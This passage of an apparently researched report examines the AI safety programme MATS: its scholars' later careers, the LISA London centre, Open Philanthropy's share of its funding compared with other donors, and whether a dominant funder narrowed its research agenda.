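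The career results come from an even smaller group, the 18 of 36 scholars who answered a follow-up survey about five months after the extension. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Independent research was the most common outcome, at 33%, followed by a PhD at 22%. One scholar had co-founded Decode Research.

Three of the 18 were unemployed, which MATS called a partial failure to prepare scholars for leaving the programme. It intended to provide more career coaching and better backup plans. Most scholars had hoped to work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One scholar joined such a company, but in a technical job outside safety.

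An earlier survey, at the end of the extension, had only 16 respondents, mostly from LISA, so it reflected few remote scholars' views. MATS acknowledged the small samples and the same risk of response bias as in its alumni surveys, but said the findings were consistent with its staff's observations and informal conversations with alumni. Those conversations could easily have missed the less successful scholars too.

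LISA, the London centre that MATS's directors helped to start, has since become larger and more independent. It became a registered charity in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant that March more than twice the size of the previous one. Smith left the board in July 2024, and the Charity Commission lists Kidd as one of five trustees.

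## How Open Philanthropy's money compared with that of other funders

Open Philanthropy probably provided 80-90% of the money donors gave the programme for its third, fourth and fifth cohorts. This share includes money for stipends but excludes grants to individual scholars, which mostly paid for their research after MATS. It also excludes the money BERI passed on to MATS Research in 2024 and 2025, because that money came from earlier donors and would otherwise be counted twice.

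No single source covers all the other funders. *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reports the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its own grants. MATS lists the donations it has received since 2024.

| Source | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | June 2022 | $316,000 | Second cohort |
| Long-Term Future Fund | June 2022 | $27,000 | Past management of the first two cohorts |
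| Long-Term Future Fund | July 2022 to April 2023 | At least $465,880 | Individual scholars |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2023 | $885,000 | General support, probably for Summer 2023 |
| Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | $282,300 | MATS London Ltd |
| Manifund donors | Winter 2023-24 | About $190,400 | 8.5 extra scholars |
| DALHAP Investments | Winter 2023-24 | Unknown | Winter 2023-24 programme |
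| Long-Term Future Fund | Spring 2024 | Unknown | 30 scholars' extension research |
| Foresight Institute | June 2024 | $70,000 | Not stated |
| Vanguard Charitable | October 2024 | $44,000 | Not stated |
| Manifund | November 2024 | $8,365 | Not stated |
| Founders Pledge | December 2024 | $584,000 | Not stated |

### Jaan Tallinn's grants

The largest known grant from another funder was $885,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It was a Speculation Grant, which the fund awards before it finishes reviewing a round of applications. MATS wrote in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that it could not have run the summer programme without Open Philanthropy and the fund's Speculation Grantors. MATS did not thank the fund for the following winter's programme, so it probably spent most of the money on the summer one.

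Open Philanthropy had just cut its support by $1.9 million from the previous round, and Tallinn's grant replaced nearly half of the lost money. This helps explain how MATS could still take 60 scholars.

The fund's full review recommended much less, only $48,000, in addition to $297,818 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process for which Tallinn was also the largest funder. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, the Speculation Grant replaced both amounts, so adding all three would overstate the support by about $346,000. The reviewers may have recommended less because MATS already had the money, but a quick decision by a few people seems to have served MATS better than the full process would have.

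Lightspeed also recommended $282,300 for MATS London Ltd, very likely the company that later ran LISA. The grant came in two parts, $185,300 and $97,000.

BERI received both of Tallinn's grants, which total $1,167,300. They may have funded most of the roughly $1,246,000 that BERI spent on MATS in 2023 beyond Open Philanthropy's grants for the third and fourth cohorts, though the amounts may be close partly by coincidence. The London grant could also have funded most of the MATS grants that BERI sent abroad.

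### Small donors and the last places

Manifund donors supported 8.5 extra scholars in Winter 2023-24 at a cost of about $190,400. This was roughly 5% of the known funding for the cohort, but it paid for 13% of the places. Small donors could add places this cheaply because a larger funder had already paid for the programme.

MATS particularly thanked Tristan Hume, a Manifund "regrantor" (someone who decides how to give away a budget provided by others). The size of Hume's contribution is unknown. On MATS's Manifund page, Hume cited Marius Hobbhahn, whose research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team and who later co-founded Apollo Research.

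Some later donors deliberately gave very little. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, made a token donation because MATS needed more money than the community fund he was using could usefully provide. Another donor gave to support MATS in a quadratic funding round, which divides a matching pool partly by how many people give to each project, so even a tiny donation can bring in more than its own value.

DALHAP Investments may have given much more, but the amount is unknown. MATS listed it immediately after Open Philanthropy among the donors who had made the winter programme possible. If the money went through BERI, it may not appear under DALHAP's name. BERI names only donors who have given permission and combines the rest into a yearly total, according to its *Transparency*.

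A small donation adds a place only while MATS is short of money and a mentor wants another scholar. In 2024 MATS said that it needed no more money for that summer's programme and asked for donations towards the next winter instead. Kidd asked for $35,000 per extra scholar for Summer 2025, up from $24,400 a year earlier.

A large funder might also give less because it expects small donors to make up the difference. Small donations would then save the large funder money without funding any more scholars. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy did this.

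### The Long-Term Future Fund was partly Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000, so Open Philanthropy provided 76% of their combined funding. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. If that percentage of the fund's grant is counted as Open Philanthropy's, its share rises to 87%.

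Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and originally evaluated the $316,000 grant, also worked for Open Philanthropy, at least by the time of the fund's 2023 report. In that report, she warned applicants not to treat the fund's decisions as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would do. The fund's managers made their own decisions, so Open Philanthropy had less control over these grants than one might expect from its share of the money.

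The fund's part in the third cohort is less clear. In October 2022, MATS named it as a supporter and told applicants that the fund would pay them $16,000 each for the main programme. Stipends for 58 scholars would have cost $928,000. Bergal and colleagues mention no grant of that size, and the fund became more selective at the end of 2022 because it had less money available. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,538,000 for the cohort in November, so Open Philanthropy probably took over the stipends.

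The fund gave more to individual scholars than to the programme. At least eight of its grants between July 2022 and April 2023 mentioned MATS, and they supported 11 people. The largest, $167,480, went to a team of four continuing a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems.

By July 2023 the fund was short of money. It had about $993,000 in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month, and had put many grants on hold. To help it become more independent, Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors over the next six months, up to a limit. Open Philanthropy therefore provided two-thirds of the matched money while the fourth cohort's scholars were looking for extension grants.

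### Estimating the share

Open Philanthropy's share varied considerably between cohorts.

| Cohort | Open Philanthropy | Known money from others | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | $1,008,127 | $316,000 | 76% |
| 3.0 | $3,585,268 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4.0 | $1,669,782 | $885,000 | 65% |
| 5.0 | $3,373,999 | $190,400, plus DALHAP's donation | Below 95% |

Open Philanthropy provided 89% of the known funding for the third to fifth cohorts combined, or 87% if the London grants to Conjecture and MATS London Ltd are included. DALHAP and any other unrecorded donors would need to have given about $1.1 million to lower the 89% to 80%. That is possible, but it is more than Tallinn's grant for the summer.

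BERI's spending gives a similar result. If other donors had paid for everything BERI spent on MATS in 2023 beyond Open Philanthropy's grants for the third and fourth cohorts, Open Philanthropy would still have provided about 81% of the money, counting AI Safety Support's grants as well.

### Did one funder narrow the research?

A funder that pays for most of a programme can influence its research without giving instructions. Kidd acknowledged in the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that MATS's choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". Kidd wrote that MATS largely agreed with those preferences but was looking for other donors so that it could support more speculative research.

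Kidd was replying to a reader who thought the summer's research was too narrow. A third of the final projects involved testing or demonstrating what AI systems can do. A fifth were in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. The reader worried that MATS favoured projects with quick, easily understood results over neglected ideas. When another commenter asked what proportions would be better, the reader tentatively suggested half those figures or less.

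Kidd defended the emphasis on methods for AI systems similar to today's, arguing that research with frequent practical tests often had the highest expected value. MATS supported more speculative work as a hedge and because it might lead to a new approach. That summer, such work included:

- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents
- simulator theory, which treats language models as simulating characters or processes
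- cooperation and conflict between several AI systems
- activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity
- cyborgism, which uses language models to extend what human researchers can do.

This shows that MATS had not abandoned speculative research, though not how many scholars worked on it. MATS had turned away only about two volunteers, so funders' preferences can't have excluded many. These preferences could still have affected whom MATS approached, who thought it worth applying and how many scholars each mentor received.

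A shortage of mentors explains some of the gaps. MATS approached seven researchers in AI governance and strategy for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. For Winter 2024-25, it received 78 applications to mentor and brought in expert advisers to help choose among them. With more applicants to choose from, funders' preferences could have more influence on the selection, but MATS can also draw on the advisers' judgment.

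MATS's plans for summer 2024 did not obviously make more room for speculative work. In Winter 2023-24, 44% of scholars' research was on interpretability, 18% on tests and demonstrations, and 17% on the oversight and control of AI systems. For the summer, MATS planned 35%, 17% and 27% respectively, which kept the combined share at 79%. MATS attributed the plan to its available mentors and research priorities, so this is not evidence of pressure from Open Philanthropy.

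The Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of the less conventional work, including one scholar's extension research on cyborgism and another's on agent foundations. It also approved $220,000 for the MATS mentor Alex Turner, even though Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, was not very excited about Turner's research direction. Habryka thought it was important to support someone whose results had shown that such doubts were at least partly wrong. A second group of grantmakers can broaden the research that gets funded, even when some of its money comes from the same source.

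### The share has grown since 2023

Open Philanthropy probably provided between 81% and 90% of MATS's funding in 2024, counting its grants to AI Safety Support. The range depends on a $660,000 payment that MATS lists under the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This payment probably came from Open Philanthropy, but other donors use the same foundation. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, was the largest clearly separate donor and gave $584,000.

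Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' share of MATS's funding rose to 98% in 2025. They gave $20,011,710, and other donors gave $429,694, excluding a transfer from BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000, about a third of its 2023 grant. At $35,000 per scholar, the other donors' money would have paid for about 12 extra scholars.

Open Philanthropy's largest payment that year, $11,823,980 in July, was almost exactly half of the two-year, $23,648,000 grant it had made in May. It paid MATS another $8.2 million in 2025, but MATS does not specify what the money was for.

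A second payment of about $11.8 million would presumably have been due in 2026, but MATS has listed no cash donations for that year, only access to OpenAI's products, which it valued at $120,000. Anthropic and Google had previously donated computing credits worth an estimated $135,000 in total. These companies also hire MATS alumni, though their donations are tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's.

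Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" (Open Philanthropy's new name), but was still raising money for 2026. MATS wanted to expand its summer and winter cohorts to 120 people each and add an autumn cohort. At $35,000 per person, an autumn cohort of the same size would cost at least $4.2 million, about ten times what all the other donors gave in 2025. None of those donors has recently given enough to make up for a large cut by Open Philanthropy, as Tallinn partly did in 2023.
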